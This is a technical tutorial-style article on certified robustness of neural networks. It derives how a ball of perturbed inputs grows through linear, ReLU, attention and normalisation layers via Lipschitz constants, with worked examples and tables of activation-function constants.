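# Passing a ball of perturbed inputs through a neural network: Lipschitz constants, ReLU and certified robustness

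## Certified robustness and the set of perturbed inputs

Certified robustness is a computed guarantee that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's prediction. An image classifier, for example, takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and returns a class such as "cat" or "truck". A certificate for one photograph consists of a distance and a proof that the classifier gives the same class to every image within that distance of the photograph.

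One of the oldest and least computationally demanding ways to obtain such a proof is to enclose all the perturbed inputs in a ball and compute, after each layer, the radius of a new ball large enough to contain everything the layer can output for points in the previous one. If the same class has the highest score at every point in the last ball, the prediction is the same for all the perturbed inputs. The size of the perturbations this method can certify depends on how fast the radius grows from layer to layer.

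### Adversarial examples

The need for proofs arose when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adding a perturbation too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier err. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A network can therefore do well on noisy test images and still have an adversarial example very close to almost every one.

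Developers can look for these weak points with attacks, which are algorithms that search the neighbourhood of an input for a perturbation that changes the class. A successful attack proves that such a perturbation exists. If an attack fails, either there is no adversarial example or the search was poor. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the network's scores fastest, and a defence can make the gradient useless to them without removing any adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on useless gradients, and attacks designed to get around this broke six of them completely and one partly. Because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, a defender has to rule out all of them, including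 those that no existing algorithm would find.

### The perturbation ball and its image

A proof that covers all small changes to an input must define "small". The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Distance here is Euclidean (the ℓ2 norm) unless another norm is named. The main alternative, the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each value separately, so its ball is a cube. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or every value to change by about a third of a step.

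A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The entries of Wz + b are called pre-activations. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. Its outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

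The image of the perturbation ball is the set of outputs the network produces from all the points in the ball. Knowing this set exactly would answer every question about robustness at x. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a program for exact verification, gives a small network whose image is easy to find. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. For x = 1 and ε = 0.5, the inputs run from 0.5 to 1.5, and so do the outputs.

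The set of outputs is much harder to work out for larger networks. A linear layer turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and the ReLU flattens every part of the ellipsoid that has a negative coordinate. The next layer tilts and stretches the resulting shape, and another ReLU flattens it again. The network is linear within each piece of the shape, because every neuron stays either active (positive pre-activation) or inactive there. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. Katz and colleagues tested their program on collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

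Katz and colleagues stated that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out two gaps in the proof. It gave no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, and its encoding of "true" and "false" as real numbers allowed spurious solutions. Sälzer and Lange repaired both gaps and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. These theorems cover input regions with flat sides, such as boxes, but not Euclidean balls, though the same combinations of active and inactive neurons arise inside a ball.

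NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues were able to prove several properties of their collision-avoidance networks because the search could ignore many of the neurons. But they expected it to perform poorly in the worst case. A general method for large networks has to give up either exact answers or a guarantee of finishing in reasonable time.

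### Outer bounds

Most methods compute an outer bound, a simple set that is certain to contain every value a layer can take on the perturbation ball, instead of the exact set of those values. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) uses a ball outer bound, which is centred on the layer's value at x and has one radius ρ, and a box outer bound, which has a separate interval for each neuron.

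The miniature network shows what happens when the computed set is too large. Suppose the network predicts class A whenever its output exceeds 0.2. For x = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true outputs are all at least 0.5, so the prediction is stable. Now suppose a method returns the interval from 0 to 2. This is a valid outer bound because it contains all the true outputs, but it also contains values below 0.2 that no perturbed input produces. The method must therefore return "unknown", which is not incorrect but leaves a robust prediction uncertified.

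If the threshold moves to 0.6, the prediction is no longer stable, because the input 0.55 falls on the other side. A faulty calculation that returned the interval from 0.7 to 1.3 would miss this input and certify the prediction anyway. A set that leaves out even one reachable output can lead to certifying a prediction that an attacker can flip, so it cannot serve as proof, however closely it matches the true image elsewhere.

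### Lipschitz constants and the spectral norm

To choose a radius that is certain to be large enough, one needs a limit on how far a layer can drive two points apart. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for all inputs u and v. The function f(t) = 3t + 1 has Lipschitz constant 3, for instance, because it triples every distance. If all inputs lie within ε of x, all outputs lie within Lε of f(x), and this is already a ball outer bound.

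The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer depends only on its weight matrix W. The outputs Wu + b and Wv + b differ by W(u − v), so the bias b cancels and the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3. It maps a disc of radius 1 to an ellipse that extends 3 units from its center along one axis and 0.5 units along the other, so a ball containing the ellipse must have a radius of at least 3.

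The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the constants of its parts. If the first layer can at most double a distance and the second can at most triple it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule for any chain in a few lines in their review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The chain's actual constant may be smaller than the product, because the second layer may shrink the direction that the first layer stretches most.

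In the miniature network, each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √2 and the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of the constants is 2. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1, because it leaves every distance unchanged. With ε = 0.5, the bound gives a radius of 1 around the output 1, which is the interval from 0 to 2 used above. With the threshold at 0.2, the bound certifies the prediction for every ε below 0.4, although the prediction is stable for every ε below 0.8.

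Szegedy and colleagues used the layer-by-layer calculation in the same paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". To find out how unstable a network could be, they bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplied the bounds. For AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier with eight layers of weights, the layer bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. As an upper bound, this allows a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the logits by a distance of up to 793.

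Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist, because the true constant may be far smaller. The method still has this limitation, and depth makes it worse. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a factor of 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes this exponential growth and notes that the network may be much less steep near a given input than the bound allows.

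A global Lipschitz bound is an upper bound on L that holds for all inputs, while a local bound has to hold only inside the perturbation ball. The function f(t) = t² has no global bound, because its slope grows without limit, but it has a local bound of 2 between 0 and 1. A local bound never has to be larger than a global one, but it must be computed again for each input.

### Margin and certified accuracy

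A radius in logit space means little unless it is compared with the margin, which is the logit of the correct or predicted class minus the largest other logit. For logits of 4.1, 2.6 and 0.3, with the first class correct, the margin is 1.5. If the second class were correct, its margin would be −1.5, and the negative sign would indicate a misclassification.

A prediction is guaranteed to be stable when the margin is large enough relative to the final radius. A large margin alone does not guarantee stability. In an ordinary ResNet-56, Brau and colleagues found that the margin around one image fell from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

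A network's certified accuracy, also called verified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a method proves the prediction stable at a stated ε. If a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and a method certifies 65 of those 80, the certified accuracy is 65%. The true share of images that are both correct and stable may be higher, because the method's bound may be too loose to prove stability for some of the other 15. Attacks give an upper bound on the true share. If an attack succeeds on 10 of the 15, the true share is between 65% and 70%.

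Certified accuracy can be modest. In 2020, Lee and colleagues reached 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. As far as they knew, nobody had previously reached a meaningful figure on this dataset with a deterministic certificate.

Correct classification must be required separately, because a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. If a network confidently classifies a truck as a cat and that prediction is certified, it will classify every image in the ball as a cat. Proving the prediction correct would require knowing the true label when the network is used. Brau and colleagues also stress that being robust is different from being certifiable. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even though no available method can prove it. For a simple linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from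 an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### Other families of defence

Adversarial training, the standard empirical defence, uses an attack to perturb each training example and trains the network to classify the perturbed example correctly. This often makes networks harder to fool, but the attack may miss the worst perturbation in the ball. Lee and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the error under attack, and certifiable training as minimising an upper bound, which is the only one of the two that can serve as a guarantee.

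Solver-based verification, such as that of Katz and colleagues, translates the network and the perturbation region into a system of constraints and searches for a counterexample. It can determine exactly whether one exists, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of neurons. Randomized smoothing replaces the original classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent class. A clear majority yields a certified radius for almost any underlying network, but the certificate holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

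Once a network's Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is deterministic. However, multiplying the layer bounds of an ordinary trained network usually gives a bound so loose that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Certifying a larger radius requires computing a tighter bound or training the network to keep the constant small and the margins large.

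## How a ball passes through an activation function

B(μ, ρ) denotes the ball of radius ρ around μ. An activation function σ with Lipschitz constant L sends every point of B(μ, ρ) into B(σ(μ), Lρ). The network already computes the new centre σ(μ) when it processes the unperturbed input, so the only extra calculation is multiplying ρ by L to get the new radius.

The proof takes two lines. For any z in B(μ, ρ),

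‖σ(z) − σ(μ)‖ ≤ L ‖z − μ‖ (by the definition of L)

L ‖z − μ‖ ≤ Lρ (because z lies in the ball).

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove a version with a weaker condition on L, in which the inequality has to hold only between the centre and each other point of the input set. The outputs of two points far from the centre may be more than L times as far apart as the points themselves, but the result still holds because the radius measures only distances from the centre.

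### From one neuron to a whole layer

Most activation functions treat each neuron separately. The i-th output is σᵢ(zᵢ) and depends on no other pre-activation. Suppose each scalar function σᵢ has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, and let L be the largest of these constants. For two vectors u and v and any p ≥ 1,

‖σ(u) − σ(v)‖ₚ = (Σ |σᵢ(uᵢ) − σᵢ(vᵢ)|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ (Σ Lᵖ |uᵢ − vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) = L ‖u − v‖ₚ.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) give this argument in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* for the case where all neurons share one constant. The same result holds for the ℓ∞ norm, with the largest entry replacing the sum. The constant cannot be made smaller, because u and v may differ only in the neuron with the steepest function.

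The Lipschitz constant of the layer does not depend on the number of neurons, so a layer of a thousand ReLUs has the same constant as a single ReLU. We therefore only need the constant of one activation function. If that function is differentiable everywhere, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that its absolute slope never exceeds. By the mean value theorem, the ratio of output distance to input distance equals the absolute slope at some point between the two inputs.

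### Why ReLU leaves the radius unchanged

ReLU has a kink at zero and no derivative there, but the signs of the two inputs are enough to find its constant. The claim is that

|max(a, 0) − max(b, 0)| ≤ |a − b|

for all numbers a and b. If both are positive or zero, ReLU changes neither and the two sides are equal. If both are negative, the left side is zero. If a is positive and b is negative, the left side is a and the right side is a − b, which is larger because subtracting a negative number adds to a. The remaining case is the same with a and b exchanged. The constant is therefore at most 1, and it cannot be smaller because two positive inputs keep their full distance. By the argument for whole layers, a layer of ReLUs has constant 1 in every ℓp norm.

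A geometric proof gives the same answer for the Euclidean norm. The vectors without negative entries form the non-negative orthant, which in two dimensions is the upper right quarter of the plane. The projection of a vector z onto this set is the point p in the set nearest to z. The squared distance from z to p is Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)², and we can minimise each term separately. The best choice is pᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is positive or zero, and pᵢ = 0 if zᵢ is negative, so the projection of z is ReLU(z).

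The orthant is convex, which means that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Projection onto a closed convex set C never increases a distance. Let P(u) be the projection of u, and let c be any other point of C. Then

(u − P(u)) · (c − P(u)) ≤ 0.

If this product were positive, a short step from P(u) towards c would lead closer to u without leaving C, and P(u) would not be the nearest point. Now take a second vector v, apply the inequality to u with c = P(v), apply it to v with c = P(u), and add the two results. With d = P(u) − P(v), the sum rearranges to

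‖d‖² ≤ (u − v) · d ≤ ‖u − v‖ ‖d‖,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖d‖ leaves ‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. If d is zero there is nothing to prove.

The argument by sign cases works in every ℓp norm, but only for ReLU. The projection argument requires the Euclidean norm and applies to projection onto any closed convex set. For example, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 is a projection onto a cube, so a network can begin with this step without increasing the ball's radius.

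ReLU therefore maps B(μ, ρ) into B(max(μ, 0), ρ). The radius stays the same, but the centre must move. If μ = (2, −1) and ρ = 1.5, the new centre is (2, 0). The point (3.5, −1) lies on the edge of the old ball, and ReLU sends it to (3.5, 0), which is exactly 1.5 from the new centre but about 1.8 from the old one. A program that kept both the old centre and the old radius would leave out an output the network can produce, so its certificates would not prove robustness.

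### The radius of a single neuron

In *Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, Lee, Lee and Park (2020) also give the ball after ReLU centre max(μ, 0) and radius ρ. They add that the ball may contain points with negative entries, although the true image has none. Their method, box constraint propagation (BCP), also needs a box, and section B.3 of the supplement derives how wide it must be.

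Suppose the input to a linear layer lies in B(μ, ρ). The i-th output is the product of the input with the i-th row of the weight matrix, plus a bias. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its change to the length of that row times ρ, so a row with the entries 3 and 4 gives a half-width of 5ρ. For an activation function the supplement gives the half-width

r̂ᵢ = L(σᵢ) ρ,

where L(σᵢ) is the Lipschitz constant of neuron i's own function. For ReLU this becomes r̂ᵢ = ρ.

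This last equation is weaker than the ball rule for ReLU, although the same ρ appears in both. Here r̂ᵢ limits the change in one neuron, while the ball's radius limits the length of the change in all neurons together. With 100 neurons and ρ = 1, the box allows every neuron to change by 1 at once, a Euclidean distance of 10. In the ball, if all 100 neurons change equally, each can change by at most 0.1. The ball rule implies the box rule for ReLU, because no single entry can change by more than the length of the whole vector's change. The converse fails because, from r̂ᵢ = ρ alone, the smallest ball one could justify for n neurons has radius √n ρ.

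The supplement justifies its formula by describing r̂ᵢ as the maximum of σᵢ(x) over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ ρ. That is correct for ReLU if the ball is centred on zero. In other cases the formula gives only an upper bound on how far the neuron can move from its value at the centre, so it is safe to use, but the neuron may not reach the bound. The position of the centre makes no difference for a linear layer, because the change W(z − μ) depends only on the displacement, but it does matter for a curved or kinked function. For a sigmoid with the ball centred on zero and ρ = 1, the neuron's largest value is about 0.73 and its largest change is about 0.23, while L(σᵢ)ρ is 0.25.

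For ReLU one can write down the true maximum deviation of neuron i:

| Centre μᵢ | True maximum deviation | Example with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| μᵢ ≥ 0 | ρ | μᵢ = 0.3 gives 0.5 |
| −ρ < μᵢ < 0 | μᵢ + ρ | μᵢ = −0.2 gives 0.3 |
| μᵢ ≤ −ρ | 0 | μᵢ = −0.8 gives 0 |

If a neuron's centre is zero or positive, its output can rise by the full ρ. If the centre is between −ρ and zero, the output stays at zero until the pre-activation rises above zero. If the centre is at −ρ or below, the output is zero for every point in the ball. The formula r̂ᵢ = ρ gives 0.5 for all the examples.

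These values also follow from a theorem of Avant and Morgansen. They consider the ratio of output change to input change, both measured from the centre μᵢ, and show that for ReLU this ratio never falls as the pre-activation rises. It is therefore largest at the largest reachable pre-activation, μᵢ + ρ. For μᵢ = −0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the pre-activation can reach 0.3, and the ratio there is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The ordinary Lipschitz constant on the same interval is still 1, because it compares any two points, not just each point with the centre, and two positive points such as 0.1 and 0.2 stay the same distance apart.

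### Constants of common activation functions

The table lists Euclidean Lipschitz constants for common activation functions and some other operations used between linear layers. In the definitions, s(t) is the sigmoid, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

| Function | Definition | Constant | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 1 | Slopes 0 and 1 |
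| Leaky ReLU | max(αt, t), usually with 0 < α < 1 | max(1, α) | Slopes α and 1 |
| ELU | t if t > 0, otherwise α(eᵗ − 1) | max(1, α) | Slope αeᵗ below zero, 1 above |
| Tanh | tanh(t) | 1 | Slope 1 − tanh²(t), largest at t = 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 1/4 | Slope s(1 − s), largest at s = 1/2 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᵗ) | 1 | Slope s(t), which approaches 1 |
| SiLU (Swish) | t s(t) | about 1.0998 | Slope peaks at t ≈ 2.40 |
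| GELU | t Φ(t) | about 1.1289 | Slope Φ(t) + tφ(t), peaks at t = √2 |
| Softmax | exponentials divided by their sum | 1/2 | Largest variance of a unit vector's entries |
| Pairwise sorting | (a, b) becomes (max, min) | 1 | Proof below |
| Max pooling, separate windows | largest entry of each window | 1 | Proof below |
| Max pooling, overlapping windows | largest entry of each window | up to √m | Each input lies in at most m windows |

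Luo and colleagues derived the Lipschitz constants of the smooth functions and checked them by using an optimiser to search for each function's steepest point. They also corrected earlier papers that gave the constant as 1 for both the sigmoid and the softmax. Those figures were safe overestimates, but in a sigmoid network the error makes the radius larger than necessary by another factor of four at every activation layer.

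Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is a more serious error than overestimating it. Brau and colleagues say that most activation functions have a constant of 1, but the slope of the GELU, which many transformers use, reaches 1.129. The GELU's curve lies below the line y = t for positive inputs and approaches that line as t grows, so it has to rise more steeply than the line for a while. The SiLU's slope exceeds 1 for the same reason, whereas the softplus approaches the line from above and its slope never exceeds 1. Ten GELU layers multiply the radius by about 3.4 and ten SiLU layers by about 2.6. A program that used 1 instead could certify predictions that an attacker can change.

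The sigmoid's small Lipschitz constant does not make sigmoid networks more robust than tanh networks. Since s(t) = 1/2 + tanh(t/2)/2, we can replace the sigmoids with tanh functions by halving the weights and biases that lead into them, halving the weights that lead out, and adjusting the next biases. The new network computes exactly the same outputs, but the factor 1/4 is now in the weight matrices instead of the activation function.

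Softmax, sorting and pooling combine several neurons, so their Lipschitz constants cannot be found from the largest slope of a single curve. For a small step along a unit vector v, the softmax output changes along v at a rate equal to the variance of v's entries under the softmax probabilities. This variance is at most 1/2, which it reaches when two classes have probability 1/2 each and v has the entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 for them. The matrix of slopes is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so 1/2 is also the largest factor by which the softmax can stretch any small step.

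Pairwise sorting takes two neurons with values a and b and returns the larger value first. Compare it on the inputs (a, b) and (a′, b′). If both pairs are already in the same order, sorting either leaves both alone or swaps both, and the distance does not change. Suppose instead that a ≥ b and a′ < b′. Sorting swaps only the second pair, and the squared distance falls by

(a − a′)² + (b − b′)² − (a − b′)² − (b − a′)² = 2(a − b)(b′ − a′),

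which is never negative. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3), for example, are about 2.8 apart before sorting and identical afterwards. This constant of 1 is one reason why designers of robust networks use sorting in place of ReLU.

Max pooling, common in image networks, keeps the largest value in each small window. When the inputs in a window change, their maximum changes by at most the largest single change, which is at most the Euclidean length of the change in that window. If the windows do not overlap, summing the squares of these bounds over all windows counts each input once, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If an input can lie in up to m windows, the sum counts it up to m times. Bartlett and colleagues obtain the factor m^(1/p) for the ℓp norm, which is √m in the Euclidean case.

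When windows of 3 by 3 pixels move one pixel at a time, each interior pixel lies in nine windows, and the factor is 3. If the windows move two pixels at a time, a pixel lies in at most four, and the factor is 2. Changing a single pixel can reach the factor of 3. If a bright pixel is the largest value in all nine of its windows, brightening it by 1 raises nine outputs by 1 each, so the output moves by a distance of 3. In the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 1 regardless of overlap.

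### Saturated neurons

The constants in the table are global, and a local constant is often much smaller. Take a tanh neuron with μ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, so its pre-activation ranges from 2.5 to 3.5. The neuron is called saturated because the curve is nearly flat in this range. The slope is largest at 2.5, where it is 1 − tanh²(2.5), or about 0.027. Replacing the global constant with this local one lowers the bound on the neuron's change from 0.5 to about 0.013. The true largest change is about 0.008.

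A ball has only one radius, however. If the layer has a second neuron with μ = 0, its slope at the centre is 1, so the largest slope in the layer is 1 again and the new ball has radius 0.5. The radius would still be 0.5 with ninety-nine saturated neurons, because the whole perturbation could go into the one neuron that still responds. A box can have a radius of 0.013 for each saturated neuron and 0.5 for the other.

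The same happens with ReLU. If every neuron in a layer has μᵢ ≤ −ρ, the whole image is a single point, so the true radius is zero. If even one neuron has a positive centre, the factor is 1 again.

### Attention

Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. The most important is dot-product attention, the central component of the transformer, which is the architecture of most language models. Its input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. For each token, the layer computes a score against every token in the sequence by multiplying both tokens by learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. It then turns the scores into weights with a softmax and outputs the weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by further learned matrices.

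Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite constant in any ℓp norm, unless its matrices are zero. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The weight of token j in the i-th output is then proportional to exp(a xᵢxⱼ), where a is a learned number other than zero. If xᵢ = 0, all scores are zero and all N tokens have weight 1/N. The slope of the i-th output with respect to xᵢ at this point is

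1/N + a · Var(x₁, …, x_N).

The variance grows without limit as the other tokens spread out, so the slope does too.

For a = 1 and the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope is 1/3 + 2s²/3. This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. When s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57. This change gives the token at 100 a score of 1 and the token at −100 a score of −1, so the average shifts sharply towards the token at 100.

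The slope of dot-product self-attention is finite at every input but unbounded over all inputs, as with f(t) = t². This is because self-attention multiplies the input by itself. The scores are computed from products of tokens, and the resulting weights multiply the tokens again. The softmax does not cause the unboundedness, since its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2.

The ball rule can still work with attention, because it needs a constant only on B(μ, ρ). Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite constant on bounded inputs, but the constant depends on the range of those inputs. Luo and colleagues collect several such local bounds, one of which contains the factor n(n + 1)(‖x‖ + δ)² for a sequence x of n tokens and a ball of radius δ. For 100 tokens, n(n + 1) alone is 10,100. Later bounds are tighter, but they still grow with sequence length or token size.

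Kim and colleagues also changed the layer by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and using the same learned matrix for both tokens in a score. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, although their bound on it in the Euclidean norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual architecture for certified image classifiers.

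### Normalisation layers

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor γᵢ and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is a projection and has Lipschitz constant 1, but dividing by the standard deviation has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, with γ = 1 and no bias, layer normalisation maps (t, −t) to (1, −1) when t is positive and to (−1, 1) when t is negative. Two inputs with t on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close, while their outputs stay about 2.8 apart.

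Implementations add a small number η to the variance before taking the square root, mainly to avoid division by zero. This also makes the Lipschitz constant finite. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives the bound N max|γᵢ|/√η for vectors with N entries. *Power law graph attention* (2026) removes the factor N, which leaves max|γᵢ|/√η. This bound is 1,000 when η = 10⁻⁶, the value in that paper's implementation, and all γᵢ equal 1. No better global bound exists in that case, because the layer divides small differences by √η when the entries of the input are almost equal. Ten such layers would multiply the radius by 10³⁰.

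A local bound can be much tighter. If the variance is at least v₀ for every input in the ball, *Power law graph attention* gives the constant max|γᵢ|/√(v₀ + η). The radius ρ determines such a v₀, because the standard deviation equals the length of the centred vector divided by √N and so can fall by at most ρ/√N within the ball. With 100 entries, a standard deviation of 1 at the centre and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation stays at or above 0.95, and for γᵢ = 1 the constant is about 1.05. But if loose bounds on earlier layers have let ρ grow to 10, the ball contains a vector whose entries are all equal, and the constant returns to 1,000.

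Batch normalisation is much easier to handle. During training it uses the mean and variance of a whole batch, but afterwards it uses stored values that don't depend on the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, point out that it then only multiplies the i-th entry by γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + η), where σᵢ² is the stored variance, and adds a fixed number. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these factors.

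They also recommend computing the constant for batch normalisation jointly with that of the linear layers before it, which can make the combined constant much smaller. Suppose a weight matrix multiplies two entries by 3 and 0.5, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. Each step has a constant of 3, so multiplying the separate constants gives 9. Together the steps multiply both entries by 1.5, so the radius grows by a factor of only 1.5.

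## What the ball bound loses at a ReLU layer

The ball B(max(μ, 0), ρ) that the rule gives after a ReLU layer usually contains many points that the layer cannot output. These points do no harm if the radius would be the same without them, but the next weight matrix may stretch them further than any point the layer can output.

### The exact image in two dimensions

With two neurons, B(μ, ρ) is a disc, and its image depends on where the centre lies.

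If both entries of μ are at least ρ, no point of the disc has a negative entry. ReLU therefore leaves the disc unchanged, and the ball outer bound is exact.

If μ₁ ≥ ρ and μ₂ ≤ −ρ, the first neuron is active on the whole disc and the second is inactive. ReLU sets the second entry to zero, which flattens the disc onto the horizontal axis. For μ = (2, −2) and ρ = 1, the image is the segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0), but the ball rule gives the full disc of radius 1 around (2, 0).

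If μ = 0, ReLU leaves the upper right quarter of the disc unchanged. It maps the upper left quarter to the vertical axis, the lower right quarter to the horizontal axis, and the lower left quarter to the origin. The mapped points all lie in the upper right quarter, so the image of the disc is that quarter.

With n neurons and μ = 0, the image fills only 1/2ⁿ of the ball's volume, which is less than a thousandth for n = 10. But a certificate uses the ball's radius, not its volume, and a set with little volume can still be as long as the ball that contains it.

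### The smallest ball around the image

Suppose one neuron has μᵢ ≥ ρ. Moving only its pre-activation from μᵢ − ρ to μᵢ + ρ stays inside B(μ, ρ), and ReLU leaves every value in this range unchanged. The image therefore contains a segment of length 2ρ, which does not fit in any ball of radius less than ρ, wherever its centre lies. So even in a layer with hundreds of neurons, ρ is the smallest possible radius unless it exceeds every pre-activation at the centre.

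A smaller ball does exist when μ = 0 and the layer has n ≥ 2 neurons. The image then consists of all points y with non-negative entries and ‖y‖ ≤ ρ. It includes the n points ρeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For any centre c, the average squared distance to these n points is

‖c‖² − (2ρ/n) Σ cᵢ + ρ².

This average is smallest when every cᵢ equals ρ/n, where it is ρ²(1 − 1/n). At least one point has a squared distance at least as large as the average, so any enclosing ball must have a radius of at least ρ√(1 − 1/n).

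The ball with centre (ρ/n)(1, …, 1) and exactly this radius contains the whole image. For any y in the image, let s = ‖y‖. The entries of y are non-negative, so their sum is at least s, and the squared distance from y to the centre is at most

s² − 2ρs/n + ρ²/n.

This expression is convex in s, so its maximum for 0 ≤ s ≤ ρ is at an endpoint. It equals ρ²/n at s = 0 and ρ²(1 − 1/n) at s = ρ, and the second value is at least as large when n ≥ 2.

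| Neurons n | Smallest radius | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7071 ρ | 29.3% |
| 10 | 0.9487 ρ | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.9950 ρ | 0.5% |
| 512 | 0.9990 ρ | 0.1% |

The last row gives the width of the fully connected hidden layers in the networks that Lee and colleagues trained on small photographs. Moving the centre at each of ten layers of this width would reduce the final radius by about 1%, even if the centre were at zero every time. It would also require more computation, because the ball's centre would no longer be the network's value at x, so a second vector would have to go through all the remaining layers.

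### Constant neurons and the next linear layer

The larger loss appears at the next layer, and it can occur even when the ball after the ReLU is as small as possible. Take the disc around (2, −2) with ρ = 1 again. The ReLU maps it to a horizontal segment, and the smallest ball containing that segment has radius 1. Let the next weight matrix be diagonal with entries 1 and 10. Its spectral norm is 10, so the ball rule gives a radius of 10. The matrix does not stretch the segment, so a radius of 1 would be enough.

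The second neuron outputs zero for every point of the disc, but the ball has a single radius, so it allows this neuron to change as much as the first. The matrix then multiplies this impossible change by 10. Without the second neuron's column, the matrix would have a spectral norm of 1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, prove that deleting a column never raises a matrix's spectral norm. A global Lipschitz bound has to keep the column because some other input may activate the neuron.

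In section B.1 of their supplement, Lee and colleagues give two reasons why a bound from the global Lipschitz constant is too large. First, a linear layer stretches most directions by less than its spectral norm, but the ball rule applies that factor to all of them. Second, the new ball after a ReLU layer includes points with negative entries, which ReLU never outputs. The supplement describes the factor for a linear layer as the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, but it is actually the largest singular value, which their algorithm does compute. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0, 5) and (0, 0) is zero, but the matrix stretches the vector (0, 1) by a factor of 5.

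Removing the points with negative entries from the disc around (2, 0) leaves its upper half, which includes the point (2, 1) that the layer cannot output. The next matrix still moves this point 10 units from the centre, so the radius does not improve. Knowing that the second pre-activation stays below zero on the whole disc does help, and BCP gets this information from its box.

### A network that computes |x|

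In a network for the absolute value, one can trace exactly where the ball bound loses a factor of two. The absolute value satisfies

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

so the first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). As in the miniature network, both have spectral norm √2, so the ball bound is 2 although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

For x = 3 and ε = 0.5, the pre-activations at the centre are (3, −3), and the first matrix enlarges the radius to about 0.71. The ReLU moves the centre to (3, 0) and keeps this radius. The second matrix enlarges it to 1, so the bound allows outputs from 2 to 4, while the true outputs run from 2.5 to 3.5.

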